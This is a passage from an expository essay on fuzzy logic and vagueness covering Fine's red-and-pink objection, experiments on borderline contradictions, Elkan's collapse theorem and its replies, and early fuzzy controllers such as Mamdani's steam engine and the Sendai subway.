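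The weights are harder to justify. Nothing in how people use "comfortably warm" seems to show that the line at 18 °C should have a weight of 0.5 rather than 0.49, so the objection about artificial precision applies to weights as much as to membership functions. Iacona and Iaquinto admit that their weights are precise and that higher-order vagueness remains unsolved. They claim only that degrees of acceptability are a better model than a sharp division between acceptable and unacceptable lines. That seems plausible for a line at 20.1 °C, which could have a very small weight instead of being wholly acceptable or wholly unacceptable.

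## Can the truth of a compound sentence be computed from its parts?

A fuzzy logician can work out the degree of truth of "A and B" from the degrees of A and B alone, while someone who uses probabilities or weighs precisifications can't. This makes fuzzy logic much easier to calculate with, but Fine argued in 1975 that it also makes fuzzy logic wrong about ordinary words.

### Red, pink and small

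Fine imagines a blob whose colour is on the border between red and pink. Suppose "the blob is red" and "the blob is pink" each have degree 0.5. Nothing is both red and pink, so "the blob is red and pink" should have degree 0. "The blob is red and the blob is red" means the same as "the blob is red", so it should have degree 0.5. But both compounds join two parts of degree 0.5, and no function of those two numbers can give 0 in one case and 0.5 in the other.

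The blob may also be a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" isn't false, because we could sharpen both words so that the blob is clearly pink and clearly small. We can't sharpen "red" and "pink" so that the blob is clearly both. If the line for "pink" is independent of the line for "small", the probability that the blob is pink and small is 0.25.

| Compound | Relation between the words | Probability | Minimum | Product | Łukasiewicz |
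|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and red | Identical | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Pink and small | Unrelated | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Red and pink | Incompatible | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

Each fuzzy rule matches probability on one row and is wrong by that standard on the other two. Supervaluation makes "red and pink" superfalse and leaves the other two compounds without a truth value.

"Or" and "if" raise the same problem. If red and pink are the only colours the blob might count as, "the blob is red or pink" is true, but "the blob is red or red" is no truer than "the blob is red". The maximum rule gives both "or" sentences 0.5. "If the blob is pink, it is not red" is true, and "if the blob is pink, it is not pink" presumably isn't. But all three fuzzy rules for "if" make both completely true, because the second half of each is as true as the first.

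Fine compares this with possibility. "It is raining", "it is not raining" and "it is cold" are each possible. "It is raining and it is cold" is also possible, but "it is raining and it is not raining" is impossible. Nobody expects to work out whether a conjunction is possible just by checking that each half is. *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (Bennett and Gomez Alvarez, 2023) describes fuzzy logic as the dominant approach to vagueness among computer scientists, but gives penumbral connections as an attraction of supervaluation.

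Some intuitions still suggest that the truth of a compound sentence can't always be computed from its parts. *Truth-Functional and Penumbral Intuitions* (Oms, 2010) gives the example of John and Joe, who are both borderline tall. Someone who knows only this will probably decline to say whether "if John is tall, then Joe is" is true. If she learns that Joe is taller than John, she will probably call it true, although both halves are as borderline as before.

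Jamie Tappenden tries to explain away the second reaction. On his view, the conditional is never false, but when both men are borderline it isn't true either. People think it is true because they use it to correct mistakes. If someone who knows that Joe is taller says "John is tall and Joe is not", a listener can reply, "Look, if John is tall, then Joe is." The correction works as long as the conditional isn't false.

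But Tappenden still needs precisifications to say which sentences can never be false. He invents the word "tung", which applies to anything over 200 kg, does not apply to anything under 100 kg, and has no other rules. "Heavy" could have the same clear cases. We could sharpen "tung" so that it applied to a 140 kg object and not to a 150 kg one, but anyone who did this with "heavy" would have misunderstood the word. A list of clear and borderline cases doesn't capture this difference. Tappenden can therefore keep truth-functional connectives, but only by putting the penumbral connections elsewhere in his theory.

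### Several kinds of "and", and cheaper calculations

A fuzzy logician could use the minimum for "red and red" and the Łukasiewicz rule for "red and pink". The Łukasiewicz rule would handle many incompatible pairs, because it gives 0 whenever the two degrees add up to no more than 1. But choosing between the rules requires knowing how the words are related, and the degrees don't contain that information.

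The Łukasiewicz rule also can't be the normal meaning of "and". In *Vagueness, Logic and Use*, Serchuk, Hargreaves and Zach (2011) repeat an example from MacFarlane in which "Jim is bald" and "Jim is tall" are each true to degree 0.5. The rule makes "Jim is bald and tall" completely false, which seems too harsh.

Another reply is that truth-functionality is a useful simplification. With 20 vague sentences, a fuzzy system needs 20 numbers to work out the degree of truth of any compound. A full probability distribution needs 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, which is one for each combination of true and false, less one because they must add up to 1. Serchuk and colleagues, who doubt that fuzzy logic is the right logic of vagueness, allow that it "might be close enough for some purposes".

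This is a good reason for an engineer to use fuzzy logic, but a probabilist who assumes that all 20 sentences are independent also needs only 20 numbers. Both shortcuts give wrong values when the words are closely related. For "red and pink", taking the minimum gives a value that is 0.5 too high, and assuming independence gives one that is 0.25 too high. A designer who knows which words exclude each other can write rules that never combine them.

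The boldest reply is that borderline contradictions are not plainly false. Fine wrote that "the blob is pink and not pink" is surely false, and many philosophers have agreed with little argument. Critics have long objected that the minimum rule can make such a sentence half true, but this would be an advantage if ordinary speakers also judged such sentences half true.

### Asking people about "tall and not tall"

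In *The Psychology of Vagueness*, Alxatib and Pelletier (2011) showed 76 students at Simon Fraser University a picture of five men in a police line-up, with heights from 163 to 198 cm. The students marked four sentences about each man as true, false or "can't tell". They were most divided about the man who was 180 cm tall.

| Sentence about the 180 cm man | True | False | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|
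| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% | 9.2% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% | 7.9% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% | 14.5% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% | 3.9% |

Far more students rejected "he is not tall" than accepted "he is tall". This suggests that people can reject a description without accepting its opposite, as one would expect if borderline sentences fall into a truth-value gap. But slightly more students accepted the contradiction than rejected it. That counts against both epistemicism and supervaluation, since epistemicists keep classical logic and would expect almost nobody to accept the contradiction, and supervaluation makes it superfalse.

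The minimum rule doesn't explain this result, even though it makes the contradiction half true if the man is exactly half tall. The rule never makes a conjunction truer than either of its halves, but of the 34 students who called "he is tall and not tall" true, at least 30 called one or both halves false, including 11 who called both false. No consistent way of rounding fuzzy degrees to "true" or "false" could produce these answers. Probability can't explain them either, because a conjunction is never more probable than either of its halves.

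Alxatib and Pelletier suggest that people switch between two readings of "tall". On the strong reading, a man is tall if he is tall on every precisification, and on the weak reading, if he is tall on at least one. People normally choose the strong reading because it is more informative, so they reject both "tall" and "not tall" for the 180 cm man. "Tall and not tall" could not be true of anyone on the strong reading, so people switch to the weak one, which makes it true of exactly the borderline cases. This accounts well for the 11 students who rejected both halves, but less well for the 19 who accepted one half and rejected the other. If people do switch readings, the experiment is also weak evidence about whether "and" is truth-functional, because the meaning of "tall" changes between questions.

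In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) gave fuzzy logic a fairer test by letting people answer in degrees. Ripley showed 149 students at the University of North Carolina seven pairs of a circle and a square, ranging from far apart to touching. Each student rated one sentence for all seven pairs, from 1 ("disagree") to 7 ("agree"). Some students rated "the circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", and others rated a shorter version or one of two "neither" versions.

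Average agreement was highest for the third pair, at 4.1, close to the midpoint of 4. This is about what a fuzzy logician would predict for a half-true sentence. But the average is misleading, because the students disagreed about which pair was the most borderline. When Ripley took each student's highest rating instead, the average was 5.3 and the most common value was 7. More than half the students gave a 6 or a 7 to at least one pair.

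A fuzzy logician can reply that a 7 might express full agreement that the sentence is half true. Ripley accepts that this is possible, but then it is unclear what scale would measure the degree of truth itself. The results fit better with Ripley's view that borderline contradictions are completely true, though anyone who holds that view has to explain why 14 students gave every pair a 1.

The students may also have shifted what they counted as "near" between the two halves of the sentence. The word "you" can shift who it refers to within a sentence only if it occurs more than once. In "Mona sees you, and Louie sees you", each "you" can refer to a different listener, but in "Mona sees you, and Louie does too", Mona and Louie must see the same one. Yet students agreed just as much with "the circle both is and isn't near the square", in which "near" occurs only once. Ripley concludes that any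 shift must happen while people judge the sentence, not in what "near" refers to.

In a study by Serchuk and colleagues, far fewer people accepted contradictions. The researchers told 350 students at the University of Calgary that a woman called Susan was somewhere between clearly rich and clearly not rich, or between clearly heavy and clearly not heavy. The students could choose among six answers, including "partially true and partially false". Only 66 of them (19%) called "Susan is rich and Susan is not rich", or the same sentence with "heavy", true, and 195 (56%) called it false. When the second half was "it is not the case that Susan is rich", 7% called the sentence true and 71% called it false.

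These answers are evidence against the minimum rule. Under that rule, anyone who thinks the simple sentence "Susan is rich" or "Susan is heavy" is partially true should think the same of the contradiction. But 76 students called the simple sentence partially true, and only 30 said the same of the contradiction. Probability and supervaluation fit these answers better, but they fit poorly with the answers to "Susan is rich or Susan is not rich". Both make it true, yet only 32% of the students called it or its counterpart true, and 39% called it false.

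The difference between 45% and 19% may be due to the materials, since Alxatib and Pelletier's students could see the man, while Serchuk and colleagues' students had only a description. The extra answer options probably also mattered, because someone who thinks a sentence is partly true has to pick something else if the only choices are "true", "false" and "can't tell". Serchuk and colleagues also complain that Alxatib and Pelletier reported hardly any tests of statistical significance.

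In another experiment, Serchuk and colleagues asked 243 students how persuasively various sentences expressed the vagueness of "heap" or "rich". Three of the sentences were versions of the sorites premise that are equivalent in classical logic.

- **If:** if X grains of sand are a heap, then X − 1 grains are also a heap.
- **Not both:** it is false that X grains are a heap but X − 1 grains are not.
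- **Or:** either X grains are not a heap or X − 1 grains are a heap.

With the Łukasiewicz "if" and the usual minimum for "and" and maximum for "or", the "if" version is always nearly true, while the "not both" and "or" versions share the same degree of truth, which can be as low as about 0.5. This agrees with the 63% of students who ranked "if" above "not both". But 67% ranked "not both" above "or", although fuzzy logic treats them as equally true. Classical logic doesn't explain these rankings either, since it treats all three versions as equivalent. The "or" version is also awkwardly worded, which may be enough to explain why people disliked it.

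Later experiments with adjectives such as "loud" and "wide" confirmed that people accept "neither" and "both" descriptions of borderline cases, but found that they clearly prefer "neither". The usual fuzzy rules don't predict this preference, because they give "neither tall nor not tall" the same degree as "tall and not tall". Supervaluation doesn't predict it either, because it makes both descriptions superfalse.

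Some researchers have instead modelled how people arrive at their answers. Paul Égré assumes that people perceive heights with some random error and can shift the standard they apply. He uses these assumptions to derive how often people accept a contradiction compared with its halves. Blutner, Pothos and Bruza's *A quantum probability perspective on borderline vagueness* extends Alxatib and Pelletier's analysis using quantum probability, whose rules for combining judgements differ from those of ordinary probability. Such models could be right about people's answers without showing which answers are correct.

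The experiments weaken Fine's claim that borderline contradictions are obviously false, but they don't support the minimum rule. They also have little bearing on the argument about red and pink, because all three of the 2011 studies used a word and its own negation, and someone who accepts "pink and not pink" might still reject "red and pink".

### Deriving the minimum and maximum

*Probability, Fuzziness and Borderline Cases* (Lawry, 2014) examines when the fuzzy rules follow from probabilities. It starts with interpretations of a language that make each simple sentence true, borderline or false. Compound sentences follow the usual three-valued truth tables, so the conjunction of a true sentence and a borderline one is borderline. A person who is unsure which interpretation is right gives each one a probability. A sentence's degree of truth is then the probability that it is true plus half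 the probability that it is borderline.

Suppose the interpretations form a single series from vaguest to sharpest, each keeping all the clear verdicts of the one before and adding more. In the series shown in the table, "the room is comfortably warm" has degree 0.7 and "power use is low" has degree 0.6.

| Interpretation | Probability | Room is warm | Power use is low | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
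| Sharpest | 0.2 | True | True | True |
| Middle | 0.2 | True | Borderline | Borderline |
| Vaguest | 0.6 | Borderline | Borderline | Borderline |
| Degree of truth | | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The conjunction gets 0.2 + 0.8/2 = 0.6, the smaller of the two degrees. Lawry proves that, for any such series, the minimum and maximum rules hold for every sentence of the language. He also proves the converse, that any assignment of degrees obeying those rules comes from exactly one series with exactly one set of probabilities.

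This gives fuzzy degrees a definite meaning. If a witness says that "the suspect is short" is true to degree 0.6, the police can take her to mean that he is clearly short with probability 0.2 and borderline short with probability 0.8. But it doesn't answer Fine's objection. The three-valued tables are already truth-functional, so if "red" and "pink" are both borderline on every interpretation, "red and pink" is borderline too and gets 0.5.

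Ordinary two-valued precisifications avoid that problem, but the fuzzy rules then hold for fewer sentences. Suppose the precisifications can be ordered from strict to lenient, so that any simple sentence true on one is also true on every more lenient one. This could happen if an object fits a word whenever it is similar enough to a typical example, and the only uncertainty is how similar it has to be. The minimum rule for "and" and the maximum rule for "or" then hold for compounds that use only "and" and "or", and for such compounds when every simple sentence in them is negated.

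The fuzzy rules can fail when a compound contains both "and" and "not". With the same degrees of 0.7 for "the room is warm" and 0.6 for "power use is low", the sentence "the room is warm and power use is not low" has probability 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1, but the fuzzy rules give it the minimum of 0.7 and 1 − 0.6, which is 0.4.

Lawry obtains a similar result for supervaluation, where each interpretation is a set of precisifications. He needs the additional condition that each set contains one precisification that makes all the borderline simple sentences true and another that makes them all false. He defends this condition by arguing that calling a conjunction of borderline sentences absolutely false would be a strong claim. But no precisification makes the blob both red and pink, so "red and pink" is absolutely false of it and the condition fails.

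Lawry points out that compounds without mixed negation are important in database queries and rule-based systems. The minimum rule could therefore be exactly right when someone searches for flats that are "cheap and central", provided the only question is how strictly to apply those words. It would be unreliable if they searched for paint that is "red but not pink".

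## Elkan's 1993 theorem that fuzzy logic collapses to two values, and the replies

The minimum rule may give "red and pink" the wrong degree, but a logic can give odd answers and still be consistent. In *The Paradoxical Success Of Fuzzy Logic* (1993), Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, made the more serious claim that a standard version of fuzzy logic "collapses mathematically to two-valued logic". If so, it can't represent degrees between true and false, which is its main purpose. The magazine *IEEE Expert* printed a longer version in August 1994, along with fifteen replies, most of them hostile, and a rejoinder. Elkan also argued, independently of the theorem, that fuzzy controllers owed little of their success to fuzzy logic.

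### Four postulates and one equivalence

The enlarged version, *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, 1994), starts with four postulates about t(A), the degree of truth of a sentence A.

1. t(A and B) is the smaller of t(A) and t(B).
2. t(A or B) is the larger of t(A) and t(B).
3. t(not A) is 1 − t(A).
4. If A and B are logically equivalent, then t(A) = t(B).

The first three are the usual fuzzy rules. The fourth makes equivalent sentences equally true, which seems reasonable, but its effect depends heavily on which sentences count as equivalent. In classical logic, "not (A and not B)" is equivalent to "B or (not A and not B)", since both mean "if A then B".

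Suppose "the room is cold" (A) is true to degree 0.2 and "the heating is on high" (B) is true to degree 0.3. Then "not B" has degree 0.7, "A and not B" has degree 0.2, and "not (A and not B)" has degree 0.8. "Not A and not B" has the smaller of 0.8 and 0.7, which is 0.7, so "B or (not A and not B)" has the larger of 0.3 and 0.7, which is 0.7. The fourth postulate requires "not (A and not B)" and "B or (not A and not B)" to have the same degree, but theirs are 0.8 and 0.7, so no two sentences can have degrees 0.2 and 0.3.

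The general proof takes four steps. Let *a* and *b* be the degrees of A and B.

1. Suppose *a* is less than *b*, and *a* + *b* is less than 1. Then "not (A and not B)" has degree 1 − *a*, and "B or (not A and not B)" has the larger of *b* and 1 − *b*. Both of those are less than 1 − *a*, so the fourth postulate rules this case out.
2. The equivalence holds for any two sentences, so we may replace A with "not A", replace B with "not B", or swap the two. From A and "not A", choose the one with the lower degree, and call that degree *x*. Do the same for B, and call the result *y*. Neither *x* nor *y* can be more than 0.5.
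3. If *x* and *y* were different, they would add up to less than 1, and step 1 would rule them out. So *x* = *y*.
4. Therefore *b* is either *a* or 1 − *a*.

If one sentence has degree *v*, every other sentence must have degree *v* or 1 − *v*. A language in which every sentence had degree 0.3 or 0.7, rather than 0 or 1, would satisfy all four postulates. But if one sentence is wholly true, as "the room is comfortably warm" is at 20 °C on our membership function, all the others must have degree 0 or 1.

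### What changed between the versions

In 1993, Elkan used "logically equivalent" to mean equivalent in classical two-valued logic, and he stated the theorem without conditions. The 1994 version does not specify what the phrase means and makes the single equivalence an explicit condition of the theorem. Elkan also concedes there that fuzzy logic keeps its many values if its only equivalences are those that follow from the first three postulates. He therefore concludes only that fuzzy logic collapses "under an apparently reasonable condition".

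The 1994 version also cites a result that Didier Dubois and Henri Prade published in 1988. They proved that if classically equivalent sentences count as a single proposition, and the degree of a compound is a continuous function of the degrees of its parts, then every proposition has degree 0 or 1. Elkan points out that the 1994 theorem is stronger in needing only one equivalence, while the earlier result is stronger in covering any continuous rules for "and", "or" and "not". Replacing the minimum with the product or the Łukasiewicz rule therefore does not prevent this collapse if every classical equivalence is kept.

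### Excluded middle in disguise

Most of the replies dispute the fourth postulate. Zadeh derives one sentence from the other to show where the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 comes from.

1. "Not (A and not B)" is equivalent to "not A or B". This is one of De Morgan's laws, and it holds in fuzzy logic. With the degrees above, both sentences have degree 0.8.
2. Classical logic lets us add "and (B or not B)", because a sentence that is always true makes no difference. In fuzzy logic, "B or not B" has degree 0.7 here, so the degree of the whole sentence falls to 0.7.
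3. Rearranging gives "B or (not A and not B)". Fuzzy logic allows this step too, and the degree stays at 0.7.

The second step uses the law of excluded middle, which fails under the first three postulates. Enrique Ruspini of the research institute SRI International makes the same point. If the fourth postulate covers excluded middle, then the larger of *a* and 1 − *a* must be 1, so *a* can only be 0 or 1. Ruspini concludes that Elkan has merely found that fuzzy logic and classical logic "are different logical systems". Dubois, Prade and the Belgian statistician Philippe Smets add that it is natural for the law to fail for a word like "tall", which applies by degrees. They also say that no author in the fuzzy literature had seriously considered the fourth postulate in Elkan's sense.

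Ruspini also objects that the postulate reverses the usual order. Logicians usually define degrees first, and then call two sentences equivalent if their degrees match whatever degrees their parts have. On this definition the fourth postulate is true but adds nothing, and Elkan's two sentences aren't equivalent. Ruspini traces the postulates to Brian Gaines, who deliberately left "equivalent" open because a many-valued logic can offer several definitions. One could instead call A and B equivalent if "A if and only if B" is always wholly true. This is the same as having equal values in Łukasiewicz's three-valued logic, but not in a three-valued logic of Dmitri Bochvar's, where "A if and only if B" takes the middle value whenever both halves do.

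George Klir and Bo Yuan, systems scientists at the State University of New York in Binghamton, go further and call it "nonsense" to define one logic in terms of another logic's equivalences. That is too strong, because probability theory also requires classically equivalent sentences to have the same probability, which is the fourth assumption of Cox's theorem. Probabilities satisfy Elkan's third and fourth postulates and can still take any value from 0 to 1, because they don't follow the first two, the minimum and maximum rules. So it is sensible to want the fourth postulate, but not together with those two rules.

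Klir and Yuan also say that the proof has a gap, because it needs eight equivalences and the theorem includes only one. Applied to a single pair of sentences, that equivalence excludes only the case in step 1, where *a* is less than *b* and the two add up to less than 1. Elkan answers that the equivalence is a pattern in which A and B can be any sentences, including negated ones. This seems right, since few people would accept the pattern for "the room is cold" and reject it for "the room is not cold".

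### How much logic is left

Elkan had expected the reply about excluded middle. Intuitionistic logic also rejects that law, because it accepts an "or" sentence only if there is a way to prove one of its halves. Yet the four postulates still allow only two values if "equivalent" means intuitionistically equivalent. Kurt Gödel found a way to rewrite sentences with extra negations so that classically equivalent sentences become intuitionistically equivalent. The first three postulates give each rewritten sentence the same degree as the original, so the 1994 proof still works.

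Ruspini replies that "not" means different things in intuitionistic logic and fuzzy logic. Gödel's rewriting turns "A or not A" into "not (not A and not not A)", which is a law of intuitionistic logic. In fuzzy logic it has degree 0.7 if A has degree 0.3. Klir and Yuan explain that when intuitionistic sentences have degrees, "not A" gets 1 if A is wholly false and 0 otherwise, so negating a sentence of degree 0.3 twice gives 1. With the usual fuzzy rule, negating it twice gives 0.3 again. Elkan's result therefore stands, but it shows only that intuitionistic logic is one more logic that differs from fuzzy logic.

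Elkan's better objection was that the surviving equivalences allow only limited reasoning. Ruspini answers with a list of the laws that hold under the first three postulates. We can reorder and regroup the parts of an "and" or an "or", delete repetitions, cancel double negations, distribute "and" over "or" and "or" over "and", and use De Morgan's laws. Dubois, Prade and Smets point to R. C. T. Lee's 1972 result on resolution, the rule behind many automatic theorem provers. Resolution takes "A or B" and "not B or C" and infers "A or C". Lee showed that if both premises have degrees above 0.5, the conclusion's degree lies between theirs. From premises of degree 0.7 and 0.6, for example, the conclusion has a degree of at least 0.6. This guarantee doesn't weaken as the chain grows, unlike in the Łukasiewicz treatment of the cooling room, where each step lowered the degree by 0.01.

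That is enough for much practical reasoning, but it doesn't cover every use of "if". Ruspini complains that Elkan discusses neither the fuzzy conditional nor its rules of inference.

#### Pelletier's different complaints

Francis Jeffry Pelletier, the philosopher who later ran the line-up experiment with Alxatib, declines to take sides on the fourth postulate. He thinks fuzzy logic has worse problems as a logic. To use it, Pelletier argues, we need to be able to say in the language itself that a sentence has a particular degree of truth, for example that "Sally is wealthy" is true to degree 0.7. But then we can also list infinitely many claims saying that "Sally is wealthy" doesn't have degree 0, doesn't have degree 0.01, and so on for every possible degree. The claims can't all be true, because the sentence must have some degree. Any finite number of them can be true together, though, because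 the sentence could have a degree they don't rule out. A proof can use only finitely many of the claims, so no proof can derive a contradiction from them. Pelletier concludes that no system of proof can capture every valid argument in fuzzy logic.

The result is correct, but it involves arguments with infinitely many premises, which nobody programs into a machine. Łukasiewicz's propositional logic, without the added statements, has a complete proof system for arguments with finitely many premises. Pelletier's other main result is more troubling. Bruno Scarpellini proved in 1962 that when Łukasiewicz logic includes "every" and "some", no mechanical procedure can list all its laws, whereas classical logic has such a procedure. Pelletier recommends using finitely many values and dividing them further when necessary, as a teacher might sort essays into good, so-so and bad, and then sort the so-so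 ones again. This avoids both problems and would make little difference in most applications. Neither problem makes fuzzy logic inconsistent, and arithmetic also has laws that no procedure can list.

### The missing air passenger

De Silva and Attikiouzel, two engineers at the University of Western Australia, thought Elkan's criticism was too mild. They imagine that John Doe's plane has crashed in a remote place and nobody knows whether there are survivors. If we give "John Doe is alive" the value 0.5, then "John Doe is dead" also gets 0.5, and under the minimum rule so does "John Doe is both dead and alive". They picture an interrogator asking two respondents about these statements. One answers that it is half true that John Doe is both dead and alive. The other says "I don't know" to the first two questions and that the last is impossible. The interrogator can easily tell that the first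 respondent is the fuzzy logic program. De Silva and Attikiouzel conclude, citing Cox, that a machine meant to reason as people do must use the laws of probability.

The example is a good reason not to use fuzzy logic when we don't know whether a passenger survived. As with the sealed bottle, the value of 0.5 measures our ignorance, and the passenger isn't a borderline case of "dead" or "alive". Dubois, Prade and Smets insist on this distinction in their reply and accuse Elkan of missing it. For incomplete information they recommend possibility theory, in which, if we know nothing about the crash, "he is alive" and "he is dead" are each possible to degree 1, while "he is both" is possible to degree 0. As with probability, the possibility of a compound statement can't always be calculated from the possibilities of its parts.

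A borderline version of the case would be harder to dismiss. Suppose doctors know everything about a patient whose brain has almost stopped working, and still can't say whether "alive" applies. If "he is alive" is half true, the fuzzy rules make "he is alive and not alive" half true too. De Silva and Attikiouzel would find that just as absurd, but a fuzzy logician could no longer answer that 0.5 stood for ignorance. The fuzzy logician would have to defend borderline contradictions, for which the experiments on "tall and not tall" give only mixed support.

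### Elkan's rejoinder

Elkan accepted that simpler equivalences would also have proved the theorem. "A and not A" and "B and not B" are both contradictions in classical logic. If they must have the same degree, the smaller of *a* and 1 − *a* equals the smaller of *b* and 1 − *b*, and the theorem follows. But nobody would be tempted to swap those two sentences in practice, so Elkan chose a longer equivalence that somebody tidying up a set of rules might use without noticing. On this reading, the theorem is a warning that anyone who rejects excluded middle must also reject many equivalences that do not resemble it.

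This claim is more modest than the one from 1993, and it is useful. Suppose a heating system counts a rule as obeyed if it is true to at least degree 0.75. In the cold room, the rule counts as obeyed if the programmer writes it as "not (cold and heating not high)", but not if a colleague rewrites it as "heating high, or neither cold nor heating high", even though the two are equivalent in ordinary logic.

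Elkan supports the warning by citing another respondent, Hamid Berenji of NASA's Ames Research Center, who remarked that engineers often compress chains of rules to save time. But Berenji's example, turning "if A, then if B then C" into "if A and B, then C", is safe when "if A then B" is read as "not A or B". The fuzzy rules then give both sentences the same degree, the largest of 1 − *a*, 1 − *b* and the degree of C. Any other simplification is easy to check, because under the first three postulates two sentences built with "and", "or" and "not" always have the same degree if they agree whenever their simple parts have degrees 0, 0.5 or 1. Elkan's equivalence has two simple parts, so there are nine combinations to check. It fails at *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.5, the counterexample that Dubois, Prade and Smets gave, where one side has degree 1 and the other 0.5.

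Elkan also concluded that long chains of fuzzy reasoning can end in inconsistency. The University of Edinburgh's *elkan feedback*, a note for students on the paper, objects that Elkan never explains why the theorem would imply this. The length of the chain seems irrelevant, because one bad substitution is enough to change 0.8 to 0.7, however few steps there are, and no number of steps will do so if they use only the laws that still hold in fuzzy logic.

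In the rejoinder, Elkan also differs from his allies by denying that every reasoning machine must use probability, since people and machines often act successfully without formal rigour. But he doubts that truth and uncertainty are as separate as Dubois, Prade and Smets believe. The degree to which a man of 1.80 metres is tall might just be the probability that someone who knew only his height would call him tall. If so, the cases of the passenger and the borderline patient should be handled the same way after all. This proposal would replace degrees of truth, but it can't show that the existing rules for them are inconsistent.

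### Later verdicts

In their conference paper *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, Dubois and Prade (1994) treated the collapse as a fact about uncertainty. If sentences are simply true or false and the numbers measure how sure we are of them, no useful set of rules can calculate the number for every compound sentence from the numbers for its parts. They also examined a calculus that could do this for almost all compounds, and found that it could express too little. Degrees of truth avoid the collapse because the sentences they apply to don't obey all the classical laws.

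Fuzzy logic can also keep Elkan's equivalence, but Trillas and Alsina (2001) found in *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* that it then basically has to give up De Morgan's laws. Suppose "A and B" is the product of the two degrees, and "A or B" is their sum, or 1 if the sum is greater. In the cold room, "A and not B" gets 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, so "not (A and not B)" gets 0.86. The other side of the equivalence gets 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7, which is also 0.86, and the two sides are equal for all other degrees too. But De Morgan's laws fail, because "not (A and B)" gets 0.94 while "not A or not B" gets 1.

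| Classical law | Minimum and maximum | Łukasiewicz "and", capped sum | Product, capped sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A and A" equals A | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| "A or not A" is always 1 | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| "And" distributes over "or" | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| De Morgan's laws | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Elkan's equivalence | Fails | Fails | Holds |

Every column has at least one failure, as Dubois and Prade's 1988 result implies. A designer therefore has to choose which laws to give up.

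Mathematicians have become less impressed by the theorem over time. A zbMATH review of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* calls Elkan's result an "almost obvious fact" and says the original paper was infamous among fuzzy logicians because it had won a prize. In *On Elkan's theorems*, Bělohlávek and Klir (2007) gave much simpler proofs of both versions of the theorem and used these proofs to argue that the claims Elkan based on the theorem were unwarranted.

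The replies are right to reject the charge of incoherence. Once the simple sentences have degrees, the first three postulates give every compound exactly one degree, so they can't contradict one another. A contradiction appears only when someone adds a classical law that those rules don't support. But Elkan's theorem does reflect a real limit, which Dubois and Prade had stated more generally in 1988. No logic can combine three attractive features: degrees between 0 and 1, continuous rules that calculate a compound's degree from the degrees of its parts, and equal degrees for classically equivalent sentences. Fuzzy logic gives up equal degrees for equivalent sentences, while probability gives up calculating a compound's degree from those of its parts alone.

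Fuzzy logic could be consistent and still be wrong about vague words. Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, also rejects Elkan's argument, but holds that fuzzy logicians still need to justify using their rules to model vagueness. Elkan's critics mostly explained why their logic need not obey excluded middle, but few explained why a rule about a cold room should become less true when someone rewords it.

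## Why fuzzy controllers worked: the dispute over practical success

For years, engineers had been selling machines that ran on fuzzy rules while logicians argued over whether those rules suited vague words. Elkan accepted that the machines worked but thought little of their success was due to fuzzy logic. A small working controller makes his argument easier to judge.

### A controller with three rules

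Suppose a heating system measures a living room's temperature and how quickly it is falling, then sets the heater's power between 0% and 100%. "Comfortably warm" keeps its membership function, which rises from 0 at 16 °C to 1 at 20 °C, and the degree of "cold" is 1 minus the degree of "comfortably warm". The degree of "cooling fast" rises from 0 when the temperature is steady to 1 when it is falling by 1 °C an hour.

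The sensors measure 17 °C and a fall of 0.6 °C an hour. The room is therefore cold to degree 0.75, comfortably warm to degree 0.25 and cooling fast to degree 0.6. The controller calculates how far each rule applies, using the minimum for "and".

| Rule | Degree to which it applies | Heater power |
|---|---|---|
| If the room is cold and cooling fast, heat at full power | min(0.75, 0.6) = 0.6 | 100% |
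| If the room is cold and not cooling fast, heat at medium power | min(0.75, 0.4) = 0.4 | 50% |
| If the room is comfortably warm, turn the heater off | 0.25 | 0% |

All three rules apply at once but call for different powers, so the controller takes a weighted average. It multiplies each power by the degree to which its rule applies and adds the results, which gives 60 + 20 + 0 = 80, then divides by the sum of the degrees, 1.25, to get 64%. Engineers call this step defuzzification because it turns the degrees back into one number that a heater can use. If the room cools by another tenth of a degree, the power rises to about 65%, whereas an ordinary thermostat set to 17 °C would go from off to fully on.

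Tomohiro Takagi and Michio Sugeno published this kind of averaging in 1985. In the older Mamdani method, "medium power" is also a fuzzy set. The controller cuts off the top of each rule's output membership function at the degree to which the rule applies, overlays the cut shapes, and takes the centre of the area under them. Both methods interpolate, filling in sensible answers between a few typical cases.

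### From a steam engine to washing machines

Lee's *Fuzzy Logic in Control Systems* (1990) lists two papers by Zadeh, from 1972 and 1973, as the start of fuzzy control, followed by the control of a steam engine in 1974. Ebrahim Mamdani and his doctoral student Sedrak Assilian ran the engine in a laboratory at Queen Mary College, London. Mamdani's *Application of fuzzy algorithms for control of simple dynamic plant* (1974) describes a program that interpreted a list of fuzzy "if" rules to control the running engine.

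Mamdani and Assilian set out to study how people could interact with a controller that learned. They began by putting a human operator's rules of thumb into fuzzy form, and the result was good enough to change the project. In *An Experiment in Linguistic Synthesis with a Fuzzy Logic Controller* (1999, first printed in 1975), they call it "far better than expected in its own right". Industry began to take an interest, and a workshop the next year produced about eight papers on fuzzy control, published in *Discrete Systems and Fuzzy Reasoning* (1976).

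The best-known application is the subway in Sendai, Japan, whose trains have run under fuzzy control since 1987. The controller had to balance safety, comfort, running time, energy use and stopping accuracy. Engineers reported that it drove as well as a skilled driver and better than a PID controller, the usual automatic kind, which responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. Japanese manufacturers then put fuzzy controllers into washing machines, refrigerators, vacuum cleaners and cameras. By 1994 the Honda Accord had one in its automatic transmission, though the brochures called it "grade logic".

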